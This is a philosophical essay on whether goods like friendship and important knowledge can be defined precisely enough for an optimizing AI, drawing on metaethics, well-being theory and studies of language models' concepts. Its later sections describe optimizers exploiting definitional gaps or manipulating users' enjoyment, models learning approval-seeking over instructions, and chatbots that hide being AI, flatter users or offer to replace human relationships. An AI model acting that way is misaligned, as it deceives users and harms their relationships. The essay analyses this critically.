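Some words do work as McDowell's opponents suggested. *From Thick to Thin* (Elstein and Hurka 2009) gives the example of an insulting word for Germans. Anyone who can tell who is German can predict its use without understanding the contempt. McDowell claims that virtue words are different. If he is right and "friend" is like a virtue word, a system with only a neutral description of friendship is in the outsider's position.

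Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects that the argument rests on a contestable intuition about an imaginary observer. R. M. Hare, one of McDowell's main targets, had the opposite intuition. He saw no reason why a hard-bitten person who cares nothing for kindness could not predict whom other people will call kind, even in slightly unfamiliar cases. Blomberg replies that Hare assumes kind people share some neutral quality, which is what is in dispute. But he thinks McDowell's side has not shown that its own intuition is correct either. Williams, for example, allowed that an observer could predict how a community will use a word by grasping the word's point in imagination, without accepting the community's values. Blomberg finds it unclear how this differs from accepting them.

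Blomberg mainly asks whether the argument refutes non-cognitivism, and he calls it remarkably weak given how often philosophers invoke it. It is also unclear what the argument shows about definitions. The outsider might fail because there is no neutral pattern in what people call chaste, or because the pattern is too complicated to spot without knowing what people care about. Roberts points out that a philosopher who believes the pattern exists can agree that the outsider is very unlikely to find it.

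### What shapelessness means

The claim that there is no neutral pattern is called shapelessness. Roberts explains the shape of a concept as whatever unites the things that fall under it. An evaluative concept is shapeless if what unites them is evaluative and no non-evaluative classification covers exactly the same things. For example, someone can be tactful by slipping away from a conversation unnoticed, or by staying and drawing attention to themselves. Interrupting is often impolite, but it can be tactful if it saves the speaker from a blunder. If tact is shapeless, all that unites these acts is that they are tactful.

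Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, states the thesis more exactly. The thesis is that the things, actual or possible, to which an evaluative word correctly applies are not united by any real similarity that people could understand in independent, non-evaluative terms. This covers similarities that are not part of the word's meaning as well as those that are.

The last clause makes the thesis much stronger. People can know what "water" means without knowing that water is H₂O, and tactful acts could likewise share a neutral pattern that no dictionary mentions. If a concept is shapeless, the things it applies to lack even a hidden pattern of this kind. Väyrynen adds that a pattern too complex for anyone to put into words would still be a pattern, so complexity alone doesn't make a concept shapeless.

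Shapelessness is compatible with the common view that things can't differ in value without differing in some other way. On that view, if one friendship is better than another, something else about them or their circumstances must differ too, but good friendships need not all share a neutral feature. McDowell pointed out that a concept could be shapeless without proving that any concept is, and Roberts accepts that neither side has a conclusive argument.

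### Learning from a limited number of examples

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that there must be a pattern. They emphasise how much people's moral judgements depend on descriptive information. Someone who hears that a friend broke a promise may think this was wrong, then change their mind on learning that breaking it saved a life, and change it again on learning that many more people died as a result. People also learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Jackson and colleagues argue that finite creatures could not do this unless the examples had something in common for them to pick up.

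A defender of shapelessness can answer that the examples do share a feature, but an evaluative one. A child learns which remarks are tactful partly by learning what hurts people and why they mind. Jackson and colleagues could then ask how the child detects this feature, if not through tones of voice, facial expressions and other things that a neutral observer could describe. Blomberg mentions a reply by Jonathan Dancy, who argued from models of how brains learn that a creature could master a concept that has no neutral shape. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, also finds no compelling reason in Jackson and colleagues' argument to give up shapelessness.

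Learning does seem to require something finite in the learner's head. But this does little to help the engineer write a definition, because people can learn things they can't put into words. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but very few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. What a person has learned can also be wrong. Ivor learned the word "friend" like everyone else and still applied it to Natasha, so even a complete description of how he uses the word would not be a definition of friendship.

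### A definition of courage

Elstein and Hurka (the same Hurka who measures the value of knowledge by its generality) think philosophers can define thick concepts. They accept that telling what falls under an interesting thick concept requires some evaluation. But they think McDowell and his followers considered only the crudest kind of definition, in which the descriptive part alone settles what the concept applies to.

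Their account of courage shows how a better definition could work. Courage involves accepting harm or the risk of it. The Spartan soldiers who stood against the Persians at Thermopylae did this, but so does someone who refuses a robber's demand for "A nickel or your life", and that is merely foolhardy. The Spartans were defending Greek civilisation, which was worth far more than a nickel. Elstein and Hurka therefore propose that, at least in cases like these, a courageous act has three features:

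- the agent accepts harm, or the risk of harm, to himself;
- he does so for the sake of goods greater than the evil of that harm;
- the act is good, because any act with the first two features is good.

This definition contains two evaluations, one of the act and one of what the agent hopes to achieve. Because of the second, an outsider who knew all the facts but not what people valued would have trouble predicting what they call courageous. Suppose someone sacrifices her career in a purely symbolic protest against a wrong her company has committed. People who think such gestures have great value in themselves may call her courageous, while those who care only about results will call her foolhardy.

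Elstein and Hurka also allow a definition to leave some of its description open. Two people can share the concept of a just distribution even if one thinks it requires equality and the other thinks it depends on merit. Similarly, "important knowledge" might mean knowledge that is worth having because of some unspecified feature of what is known. If Hurka then said that the feature is generality and Alston said that it is a connection with our interests, they would be disagreeing about the same thing.

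These definitions are short and may well be correct. They reduce thick concepts to thin ones plus description, but they do not remove the evaluation, because the engineer would still have to decide which goods are worth dying for and which facts are worth knowing. Elstein and Hurka are more optimistic than McDowell that such decisions follow a pattern. They think some property always settles what a thick word applies to, even if the word's meaning doesn't specify it. Finding that property would take moral argument.

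### Horses and selfish acts

Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness would reveal anything special about value. Philosophers usually support the thesis by pointing out that nobody can say what all cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. But nobody can easily say what all horses, red things or pains have in common without using those concepts either, so the difficulty probably isn't due to evaluation. He thinks it could show at most that cruelty doesn't reduce to something else.

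This is reassuring for a philosopher writing a list, because people can recognise friendships without a definition, just as they buy, breed and count horses without one. But for the engineer, it suggests that removing every evaluative word from the list would not make its items easy to define. Even "knowledge", with no adjective, is hard to define. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that philosophers have spent whole careers trying to define knowledge, truth and probability without producing a widely accepted analysis.

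Väyrynen also argues that some apparent shapelessness comes from words whose standards vary with context. Elstein and Hurka imagine a strict impartialist who thinks it selfish to choose 10 units of happiness for oneself over 11 for other people. Someone who thinks people may favour themselves to some extent would accept that choice, but might still call it selfish to choose 10 units for oneself over 1,000 for others. Väyrynen points out that once a context fixes the threshold, everything above it shares a neutral feature. Philosophy departments set a standard in a similar way when they hire, by deciding how much originality, clarity and rigour matter to them.

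The engineer could similarly set a standard of importance for each user, perhaps giving news about the family more weight than news about the stars. This might produce a usable definition of important knowledge for that person, but somebody would first have to choose the weights, and the system would apply them consistently even if they were bad.

### The list-writer's dilemma

Anyone who writes a list for a machine to follow seems to face a dilemma. A purely descriptive definition is open to counterexamples, while one that includes a word like "worthwhile" can exclude them only by leaving the reader to judge what is worthwhile.

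The earlier attempts to define a friend ended by requiring that friends value each other for the other's own sake and that each has interests of their own. The first requirement is evaluative, though it sounds descriptive, because valuing someone in this way includes wanting to benefit them, and benefiting people means making their lives go better. An engineer who wants a neutral definition has to replace "benefit" with something else.

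Suppose the definition says that friends try, for each other's sake, to get each other what they want. A man who keeps his alcoholic neighbour supplied with whisky because he likes to see him happy meets this condition, while a woman who takes a drunk friend's car keys seems to violate it.

The engineer could change "what they want" to "what they would want if they were sober and well informed". That probably deals with the whisky and the car keys, but not with Rawls's mathematician, who is sober, knows all her options and wants to count blades of grass. A companion who found her new lawns to count would satisfy the new definition. Many list theorists would think she had a better friend in a colleague who kept inviting her to dinner and telling her about interesting theorems, but he might not satisfy it.

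The engineer finally writes that friends try to do what is really good for each other. This works for all four people, provided that whoever applies it knows what is good for them. But the objective list was supposed to supply that knowledge. Friendship is also on the list, so its entry now depends on the other entries and on itself. A philosopher can accept this, since people know a good deal about what is good for each other before they have a theory of it. But the engineer can't finish defining friendship before starting on knowledge.

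If the system judges, it needs its own standard of what is good for people. If users judge, they may do so badly. The users who preferred an agreeable chatbot might well have called their conversations with it worthwhile.

Elstein and Hurka's approach makes the dilemma less severe, because a definition can confine the value judgement to one part of it. We can see that Natasha was not Ivor's friend without deciding what is good for him, because her motives are a fact about her psychology. Descriptive conditions can therefore exclude many counterfeits, although it may be hard to check whether someone meets them. They are much less useful against trivial instances, such as knowledge of facts about grass, which only the word "important" excludes.

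### Short definitions, finite definitions and patterns

People who call a good such as friendship indefinable may mean that it has no short definition, that it has no finite definition, or that its instances share no non-evaluative pattern. All three claims are about definitions in non-evaluative terms. If evaluative words are allowed, a definition can be short, as Elstein and Hurka's definition of courage is.

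A good could lack a short definition and still have a finite one, just as a friend's face has no short verbal description but could be picked out by a long enough list of measurements. A good could also lack a finite definition and still have a neutral pattern. Cats resemble one another, but if Waismann is right about open texture, no finite definition of "cat" settles every strange case that might come up. If friendship had no such pattern, a neutral definition would have to list friendships case by case, and the list would probably never end.

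| Claim about a good such as friendship | Arguments for it | Arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| It has no short neutral definition | Repeated failures to define it and similar concepts | Nobody has ruled out a future success |
| It has no finite neutral definition | McDowell's claim that every code would meet cases it gets wrong; open texture | People learn the concept from a limited number of examples |
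| It has no non-evaluative pattern | The outsider's failure to predict how people use the word | Jackson and colleagues' argument from learning; the pattern may just be hard to find |

The evidence is good for the first claim but weak for the third. Väyrynen's comparison with horses suggests that the claims could all be true of friendship without showing anything special about value, though it doesn't count against any of them.

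None of these claims should trouble someone who writes a list for human readers, because the readers can use their own judgement. The first is already serious for an engineer, because a perfect definition of a million clauses is useless to someone who can't discover the clauses, and an optimizer will search for the gaps in whatever the engineer writes instead. If the second were true, the engineer could never finish patching those gaps, although this matters only if some of the remaining gaps allow very bad outcomes. The third would mainly trouble someone who hoped to replace evaluation altogether, perhaps by having a machine find a neutral pattern that people can't state.

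An engineer who only wants to exclude hollow cases could use a strict test instead of a full definition. For example, the system might count a friendship only if two living people have known each other for ten years and each has privately said that they would miss the other. This would exclude every chatbot, and probably Natasha, but also every new friendship. A system that maximised the count would have no reason to help people make new friends unless it looked a decade ahead. Some hollow cases might also pass the test, since a captive may come to miss a captor. Defenders of shapelessness think that a feature that counts in favour of applying an evaluative word in one case can count against it in another.

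## Does it help to require that people enjoy or value the good?

The engineer could require that any good on the list count only if the person enjoys or values it, instead of refining each definition. Frankena held a similar view about knowledge and power. The requirement would rule out the 55 hours of clicking, if nobody enjoys them. It would also give a say to the people whose lives are at stake, who seem well placed to notice when a supposed good does nothing for them.

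Philosophers call a theory of well-being "hybrid" if it holds that a thing benefits someone only when it is objectively worthwhile and the person enjoys or values it.

### Parfit's suggestion

Hybrid theorists usually start from two objections. If only pleasure matters, a life of eating chocolate and rolling in the mud could be ideal, and if only goods such as knowledge and achievement matter, so could a life in which the person felt nothing. Adding pleasure to the list beside knowledge may not answer both objections because, as Hurka (2019) points out in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, sufficiently intense pleasure might still make up for having no knowledge at all, and vice versa.

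Parfit suggested that hedonists and objective list theorists had each seen only half of the truth. Perhaps what is good for someone is to have knowledge, engage in rational activity, love and be loved, and be aware of beauty, while strongly wanting these things. On this view, knowledge or love that brings no pleasure has no value, and neither does pleasure in many other things.

Parfit was relying on G. E. Moore's idea that the parts of an organic unity, like the connected truths in Hurka's model of knowledge, can be worth more together than apart. He used it to answer an argument for hedonism. Some hedonists argue that knowledge would not be good if it brought no enjoyment and nobody wanted it, so all the value lies in the enjoyment. But suppose the value of a piece of knowledge is its worth multiplied by the person's enjoyment of it. With a worth of 2 and an enjoyment of 3, the value is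 6. Taking away the enjoyment leaves zero, but so does taking away the worth, so the same argument would show equally well that enjoyment has no value.

Hurka calls a theory of this kind radical, because neither part has any value alone. On a moderate theory, each part has some value alone and the combination adds more. For example, the total might be the sum of the two numbers plus their product. The same piece of knowledge, when enjoyed, would then be worth 2 + 3 + (2 × 3) = 11, while unenjoyed knowledge would be worth 2 and enjoyment of something worthless would be worth 3. Parfit said that each half alone would have "little or no value", which fits either kind of theory.

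### Loving what is worth loving

Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, uses the same structure to explain meaning, which she considers an ingredient of a good life distinct from both happiness and morality. She says meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". A person must love something worthy of love and actively do something about it. A woman whose world revolves around her pet goldfish, or a man who lives to make handwritten copies of *War and Peace*, loves something that isn't worthy of that love.

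A worthy result is not enough either. The gods condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever. Wolf imagines that, without his knowing, the stone scares away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. She thinks this doesn't make his life more meaningful if he doesn't care about it.

Adams (2002), in *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods*, applies the idea to well-being as a whole, which he describes as "a life characterized by enjoyment of the excellent". Excellence is the goodness of whatever is worthy of love or admiration. The abstract of his chapter *Well-being and excellence* lists a sunset, a mathematical proof, an unselfish deed and an athletic performance as examples, so good play could qualify. Shelly Kagan has explored a similar theory, on which people are well off if and only if they have objective goods in their lives and take pleasure in them. For Joseph Raz,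 well-being is instead mainly success in pursuing worthwhile goals.

### Pleasure in a good that is really there

Hurka thinks that hybrid theorists often confuse having a pleasure at the same time as a good with taking pleasure in that good. Someone who eats chocolate while reading poetry that does nothing for them has both a pleasure and a good, but the pleasure is in the chocolate. A hybrid theorist wants them to enjoy the reading for its own sake. Enjoying it only because it will impress a potential partner doesn't count.

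The good must also be present. Aristotle may have taken great pleasure in his knowledge of the laws of motion, but his physics was largely false, so he was enjoying knowledge he didn't have. Ivor likewise enjoyed having Natasha as a friend when she wasn't one.

Kagan adds that the pleasure and the good must be properly connected, and Hurka finds it plausible that this means the good must cause the pleasure. Suppose a woman's friend cares about her, but she enjoys the friendship only because of affectionate messages that an app has forged in the friend's name. Her pleasure is directed at a real friendship, but the friendship does not cause it.

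Both Kagan and Adams find it hard to specify the right connection between enjoyment and the good. Woodard discusses Adams's example of a woman who swims the English Channel in *Hybrid Theories*. The swim is mostly cold, tiring and anxious, but she savours the achievement afterwards, and Adams counts it as something she enjoys. Measuring her enjoyment only during the swim would miss this. But if she took no pleasure in the achievement until decades later, it would be less clear that she had enjoyed the good.

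### Four cases

The engineer can apply these conditions to four people. The first is happy with a simulated companion. The second is Rawls's mathematician, who in this version loves knowing how many blades of grass there are. The third is a cardiologist who understands the heart superbly but finds it boring. The fourth has depersonalisation disorder and feels nothing for an old friend, but still values him and looks after him.

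| Person | Favourable attitude? | Is the good present? | Is it worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy user of a simulated companion | Yes | No, if friendship requires mutual care | A real friendship would be |
| Devoted counter of grass | Yes | Yes, she has knowledge | Hardly |
| Bored expert | No | Yes | Yes |
| Friend who feels nothing | No enjoyment, but he may want the friendship | Yes | Yes |

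The happy user's case fails only because there is no friendship, and asking about the user's attitudes wouldn't reveal that. Some users would say they enjoy the conversation itself, which is real. But the engineer still needs a definition of friendship to decide whether the conversation counts as friendship.

The mathematician meets every condition except worth. Her count is correct, she loves knowing it for its own sake, and the knowledge causes her delight. Her attitude could be the same as that of an astronomer who is delighted to learn how stars form.

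The attitude condition excludes the bored expert, but her knowledge probably wasn't hollow. Hurka imagines that Picasso painted and Tiger Woods played golf only for the money, and that either would have counted blades of grass if it had paid better. He supposes that they had other pleasures, so that general joylessness doesn't affect the comparison. He grants that their lives lack something, but thinks they are considerably better than if the two men had earned the same money by counting grass. This seems right, and it counts against radical theories, which hold that the painting and the golf add nothing.

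The friend who feels nothing does not meet the requirement if it is enjoyment, as Kagan proposes, but may meet it if wanting is enough. Hurka sees no reason to insist on pleasure, since wanting a good thing for its own sake is an equally suitable response. But accepting wanting also lets in more hollow cases, such as that of Mollie, the compulsive gambler, who badly wanted to be at her machine even though she seems to have had little fun there.

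Requiring that people enjoy or value the good therefore excludes joyless instances, some of which may be good for people anyway. It doesn't exclude the enthusiast's hollow good, which only the requirement of worth excludes. The engineer was unable to draw this boundary between what has worth and what doesn't. Wolf says she has no theory of objective value, let alone a foolproof procedure for identifying what has it. She suggests that an activity's usefulness counts in its favour, but that is little help with play. On Adams's theory, things are excellent by resembling God, but the engineer would find that resemblance no easier to measure.

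### Producing the attitude directly

An optimizer could also meet the attitude condition by changing people instead of supplying better goods. Wolf discusses the philosopher Richard Taylor's version of the Sisyphus myth, in which the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that makes him love rolling stones more than anything else. Taylor thinks this turns a dreadful existence into an exceptionally good one.

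Wolf can think of only two ways the drug might work. It might make Sisyphus see something in stone-rolling that isn't there, or it might dull his mind so that he no longer notices how futile the work is or imagines anything better. Either way, he is deluded or diminished, and in that respect worse off than before. People may disagree about whether he is better off overall, but as Wolf says, they can agree that it would be better still not to be Sisyphus.

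The engineer's system might have the same option. Suppose it multiplies worth by enjoyment, as on the radical theory. A friendship with a worth of 10 and an enjoyment of 8 scores 80. Counting grass should have a worth of zero, but the system mistakenly gives it 0.1. If enjoyment can't exceed 10, the mistake does little harm, because counting never scores above 1. But if a drug could raise the enjoyment of counting to 1,000, counting would score 100 and outscore the friendship. The drug might also increase the enjoyment of friendship, but it is much easier to supply people with grass to count than with friends.

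Kagan's requirement of a proper connection seems to help, since the drug makes Sisyphus happy, not the stone-rolling. But good teachers also change what people love, and nobody thinks a once-bored pupil's enjoyment of Bach is hollow because a music teacher brought it about. The difference is presumably that the teacher helps the pupil hear what is good in the music, whereas stone-rolling has nothing good in it to notice. To distinguish teaching from drugging in this way, the system would again need an account of what is worth loving.

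### Does a benefit need both parts?

Hooker doubts that both parts are necessary. Woodard quotes his example of Ajay, who has some success in worthwhile pursuits and then discovers a drink he can savour each night before bed. Hooker thinks the drink makes Ajay slightly better off. He also thinks that a worthwhile achievement can benefit someone who never pursued it and even resents it.

Woodard describes several replies to the intuition that unenjoyed goods can benefit people. A hybrid theorist can reject it, as hedonists do when they deny that unenjoyed achievements are good for anyone. Kagan suggests that objective goods can make someone's life go fairly well without making the person well off, so the intuition may be correct but concern something other than well-being.

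Adams holds that enjoying a physical pleasure is normally enjoying healthy life, which is excellent. Kagan suggests that people who enjoy a sensation may be enjoying the goodness of their own bodies. Either view would explain why Ajay's drink is good for him. But if worth is so easy to find, requiring it excludes much less. For example, a contented Sisyphus might meet the requirement by enjoying the exercise.

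Fanciullo (2020), in *Reviving Hedonism*, asks whether the value in a hybrid theory comes from the objective good or from the pleasure. If it comes from the objective good, it's unclear why it should depend on pleasure. If it comes from the pleasure, and only pleasure in objective goods counts, then a life containing only false pleasures would be no better for the person than never having lived. Fanciullo finds this too extreme and argues that every pleasure is good for the person to some extent, and that a worthwhile object can make it better. Woodard also thinks a hybrid theorist can let each part increase the value of the other without making both necessary.

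These moderate views fit Ajay's case better, but they are riskier for the engineer. If the worth of what we enjoy only increases the value of the pleasure, the happy chatbot user's pleasure still counts, though for less, and a system could make up the difference by producing more of it. Fanciullo is inclined to deny that pleasure in good things is worth more than any amount of other pleasure, so on his view enough hours with a chatbot could outweigh a friendship.

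### Hurka's objection

Hurka argues against the usual view that hybrid theories join a subjective element to an objective one. A pleasure contributes to the whole because it is fitting, meaning that it is an appropriate response to its object. The chocolate-eater shows that just being a pleasure isn't enough. Whether a pleasure in poetry is fitting doesn't depend on whether the reader wants it or takes further pleasure in it, so fittingness is an objective property even when a feeling has it.

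Painful attitudes can be fitting too, such as shame at one's own malicious desire. Hurka asks whether combining the desire with the shame also adds value. If so, pleasantness isn't what matters, and the theory combines two objective elements. A hybrid theorist can deny that the shame adds anything, but then has to explain why pleasure in something good adds value when pain at something bad does not. Hurka finds no persuasive explanation.

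Hurka thinks this also weakens the case for organic unities. On an attractive account of virtue, fitting attitudes are virtuous, and objective lists often include virtue already. Suppose knowledge is worth 5 and a fitting love of it is worth 3. Someone with both has 8, and someone who lacks either has less, even without a bonus for the combination. He allows that there may also be a bonus, but it's hard to tell, since the missing part would explain much of the shortfall.

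If Hurka is right, the engineer can't use people's attitudes as an independent check on the list. The mathematician's enthusiasm contributes to the whole only if it is fitting, and judging that requires already knowing whether blades of grass deserve it.

### Likings that need no justification

Other philosophers object that this gives people's attitudes too little weight. Someone who prefers pears to apples is better off with a pear, even though pears are no more worth liking. On this view, a theory has a truly subjective element only if liking something can make it good for a person even when nothing about it merits being liked. The mathematician would then gain something from counting grass just because she likes it. Objective goods could also benefit people who don't like them, as when a child who never comes to enjoy the violin still develops a talent by practising.

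Woodard reports an example from Chris Heathwood that supports this view. Someone wants to reward a friend who would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert but would only mildly enjoy hearing Miles Davis. A hybrid theory that gives enough weight to the quality of the music implies that the friend would have a better evening hearing Davis, which seems wrong. Woodard replies that other hybrid theories put the friend's enjoyment first.

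Philosophers who give liking this larger role can still hold that a good life as a whole must be acceptable in both enjoyment and worth. Enough suffering can ruin a life full of knowledge and friendship, and a life with no connection to anything worthwhile isn't good, however much the person enjoys it. The mathematician's counting could then be a small benefit within a good life without being enough to make a life good.

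This seems a sensible way to decide what to leave to people's likings and what to settle by the list, and it would let the engineer leave the choice of concerts to the users. But the system would also need a way to distinguish matters of taste from other preferences. Preferring Madonna to Miles Davis may be a matter of taste, but preferring a chatbot to a friend is not if friendship belongs on the list.

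## Can a machine learn the boundaries of these goods from human data?

An engineer could train a system on examples of friendship instead of defining it, since people learn the word "friend" from examples. Language models train on vast amounts of human writing, including novels about false friends, letters to advice columns and philosophers' arguments about chatbots, so they may have learned the concept too. If so, the engineer would only have to tell the system to use it.

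For learning from human data to work, a model must classify ordinary cases as people do. It must also classify cases unlike any in its training data as people would, because a powerful optimizer will find such cases. And it must act on these distinctions, since a system that can tell real friendship from counterfeit friendship may still produce the counterfeit kind.

### Do different learners find the same concepts?

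One reason for optimism is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) suggests that most of the high-level concepts people use are natural in this sense. Roughly, a natural concept summarises in a few terms all the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away. The standard example is a gas, which contains an enormous number of molecules, but predicting its effect on the rest of the room requires little more than its temperature and pressure. Any good predictor, human or machine, should therefore discover temperature.

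*Natural Latents* (2025) proves a version of this for two idealised learners that model the same environment in different ways. Roughly, a concept in one learner's model is certain to translate into the other's if it accounts for everything that separate parts of the environment reveal about each other and can be worked out from any one of those parts. Temperature meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium, where a thermometer in any corner gives the same reading. The result also allows for small errors.

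Friendship probably fits these conditions less well. Natasha's kindness to Ivor, even over years of evenings, did not reveal whether she cared about him for his own sake. Two learners might still share the concept, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* defends the weaker claim that learners may converge on a concept because they have similar data and similar needs, and then diverge when their design or training changes. It draws an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar shapes, because both need to swim fast. Squid hunt in the same sea but have no spine, and look nothing like either. One commenter replied that the most important needs, to predict well and to save time and memory, are more or less universal, but guessed that "good", as people understand it, is not a natural abstraction.

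A related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, holds that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures of similarity can rise just because networks get larger. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of concepts disappeared, but items still had similar nearest neighbours across networks, even when one network worked with text and another with images. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can make the overall convergence disappear, so they consider the question of overall convergence open.

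Agreement between two systems about what is similar to friendship is encouraging for an engineer, but it doesn't show that they draw the same boundary around friendship. A good counterfeit is designed to be very similar to the real thing, so both systems could recognise the similarity and still disagree about whether the counterfeit counts as friendship.

### Ordinary cases

In the 1970s psychologists asked people which things belong to categories such as birds and furniture, and how typical each one is. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared these answers, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with the internal representations of more than 40 language models. The study used an algorithm to sort each model's representations into groups, then measured how well the groups matched people's categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The models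 scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

The models did worse within each category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but for most models the correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. This matters for friendship because the engineer wants to know which cases are central and which are marginal, as well as which count at all. However, Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' internals, so they couldn't test the leading commercial models. A model may also answer questions better than the layout of its representations suggests. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that representations from Llama 3 70B, whose internals are public, do predict people's judgements of similarity and category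 membership.

Asking models directly gives mixed results too. *Hey, guess what* (2026) compared people's judgments of which events are typical with answers from 28 combinations of model and prompt. Only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above 0.4 for both typical and atypical events, again on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement.

Studies of moral concepts are more relevant to these goods than studies of categories like birds and furniture. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models learn from text alone to separate different kinds of moral concern, much as people do. But Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models weigh these concerns differently from a representative sample of people, and that the differences grow as models become more capable. If that trend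 continues, the engineer can't rely on more capable models to remove the differences.

Models also sometimes confuse one kind of value with another. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote four versions of each of 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very wrong to very good, with more grammatical errors in each version. The correlation between people's grammar ratings and the morality of the actions was only 0.05, but for several open-weight models it was about 0.4. On a scale from −10 to 10, one of these models, Qwen2.5 7B, rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 and the grammar of a sentence about paying for clean water in villages 9.29.

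The commercial models didn't make this mistake about grammar, but some made a similar one about prices. GPT-5.4 nano tended to price an object higher when the sentence mentioning it described a good deed. When Cho and colleagues reversed the part of a model's internal activity that represents morality, its ratings of grammar and price became more accurate, which is good evidence that moral evaluation was interfering with those ratings.

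List theorists also need to distinguish between kinds of value. Two old friends who keep each other drinking may have a real friendship that only harms them. A model that confuses these kinds of value might deny that they are friends, or might accept a pleasant counterfeit friendship as real because everyone in the story is kind.

Models can also reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared how people and five models judged the motives behind acts of disclosure. The models reproduced some of the broad pattern of people's judgements but judged the acts to be kinder and less hostile than people did. In four of the five, judgements of a person's character also depended less on whether the person had competitive motives than people's judgements did. Such errors are worrying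 in a system that has to judge Natasha's friendship, because her motives are the only thing wrong with it.

### Cases unlike the data

A model could agree with people about familiar cases because its training data included those cases or similar ones. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with 30 moral scenarios from published studies. They changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, to give it a quite different meaning. 374 people and four models rated the original or the reworded version from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

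| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |

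The correlations between people's ratings and the models' fell from 0.97–0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.46–0.64 on the reworded ones. The rewording moved people's ratings by 2.2 points on average but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.4.

Part of the fall probably occurred because people rated many of the reworded scenarios near the middle of the scale, which left less variation for the models to match. But the models also rated giving an elder a shave almost the same as humiliating him, which is a mistake. Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize by similar wording and not by similar meaning. Four models that are now old are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and current models may well distinguish such scenarios.

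Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, found better generalization. They ran five experiments with 13 models on how people apply rules when a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. For example, if an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean, a visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, while one with filthy bare feet does the opposite. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models judged either published cases or new ones that the researchers wrote after the models' training ended.

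Wording and purpose both influenced the models, as they did people, in the old and new cases. People gave slightly less weight to wording in the new cases, which the researchers had not predicted. All four models showed the same shift, which they could hardly have memorised.

But the new cases closely resembled the old ones. For example, a scenario about a restaurant that bans dogs to prevent disturbance had a squawking parrot in place of a naughty monkey. The experiment shows that a model can apply a concept to new examples of a familiar kind, but a companion that is indistinguishable from a friend, except that it cares about no one, is a new kind of case.

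### Knowing and caring

A future model that classifies every case correctly might still not solve the engineer's problem. A system clever enough to be dangerous would probably understand that people who ask for friends don't mean a chatbot, but a system can understand what people want without aiming at it. Natasha was able to imitate a friend because she knew very well what Ivor wanted from one.

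The engineer could try to close this gap by giving the system the goal of doing what people really mean. But somebody has to build that goal in, and a system without it has no reason to adopt it just because it understands what its builders intended. If the builders get the goal slightly wrong, the system may later recognise the mistake and have no reason to correct it.

AI researchers first made this argument about a simple system that would be given a goal before it became intelligent. Its builders couldn't refer to a concept that the system had not yet learned. Language models learn a great deal about friendship from text before developers train them to behave in a particular way, so developers can use the concept in an instruction, such as one to be honest about friendship. But developers still shape a model's behaviour largely by rewarding replies that people or other models approve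 of, and the model can learn from this to seek approval instead of following the instruction.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for chatbots, gives some idea of how far models' behaviour lags behind their understanding. The researchers drew up its principles with advice from psychologists. Chatbots should be open about not being human, should protect users' relationships with other people, and should not prolong conversations for no good reason. The researchers collected 969 opening messages, 322 of them real messages to ChatGPT and the rest rewritten from real ones. They checked the replies for 3,147 possible violations, such as claiming to have a body, flattering the user or offering to take the place of human company.

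In May 2026 they released results for 22 models. The best, GPT-5.5, failed 27.2 per cent of the checks. They have since added four models from September.

| Model | Released | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 19 months before Grok-4.7 | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 28.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 | September 2026 | 13.8% |

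Developers can improve this behaviour quickly. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again did best on 229 longer conversations that the researchers kept secret, so the gains don't come only from training on the published messages. Capability alone doesn't produce the improvement either, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both beat Grok-4.7 on general tests. The two most common failures were not saying that they were AI when a user seemed to take them for a person, and offering themselves as a replacement for human relationships. Each had a failure rate of 63 per cent across all 26 models.

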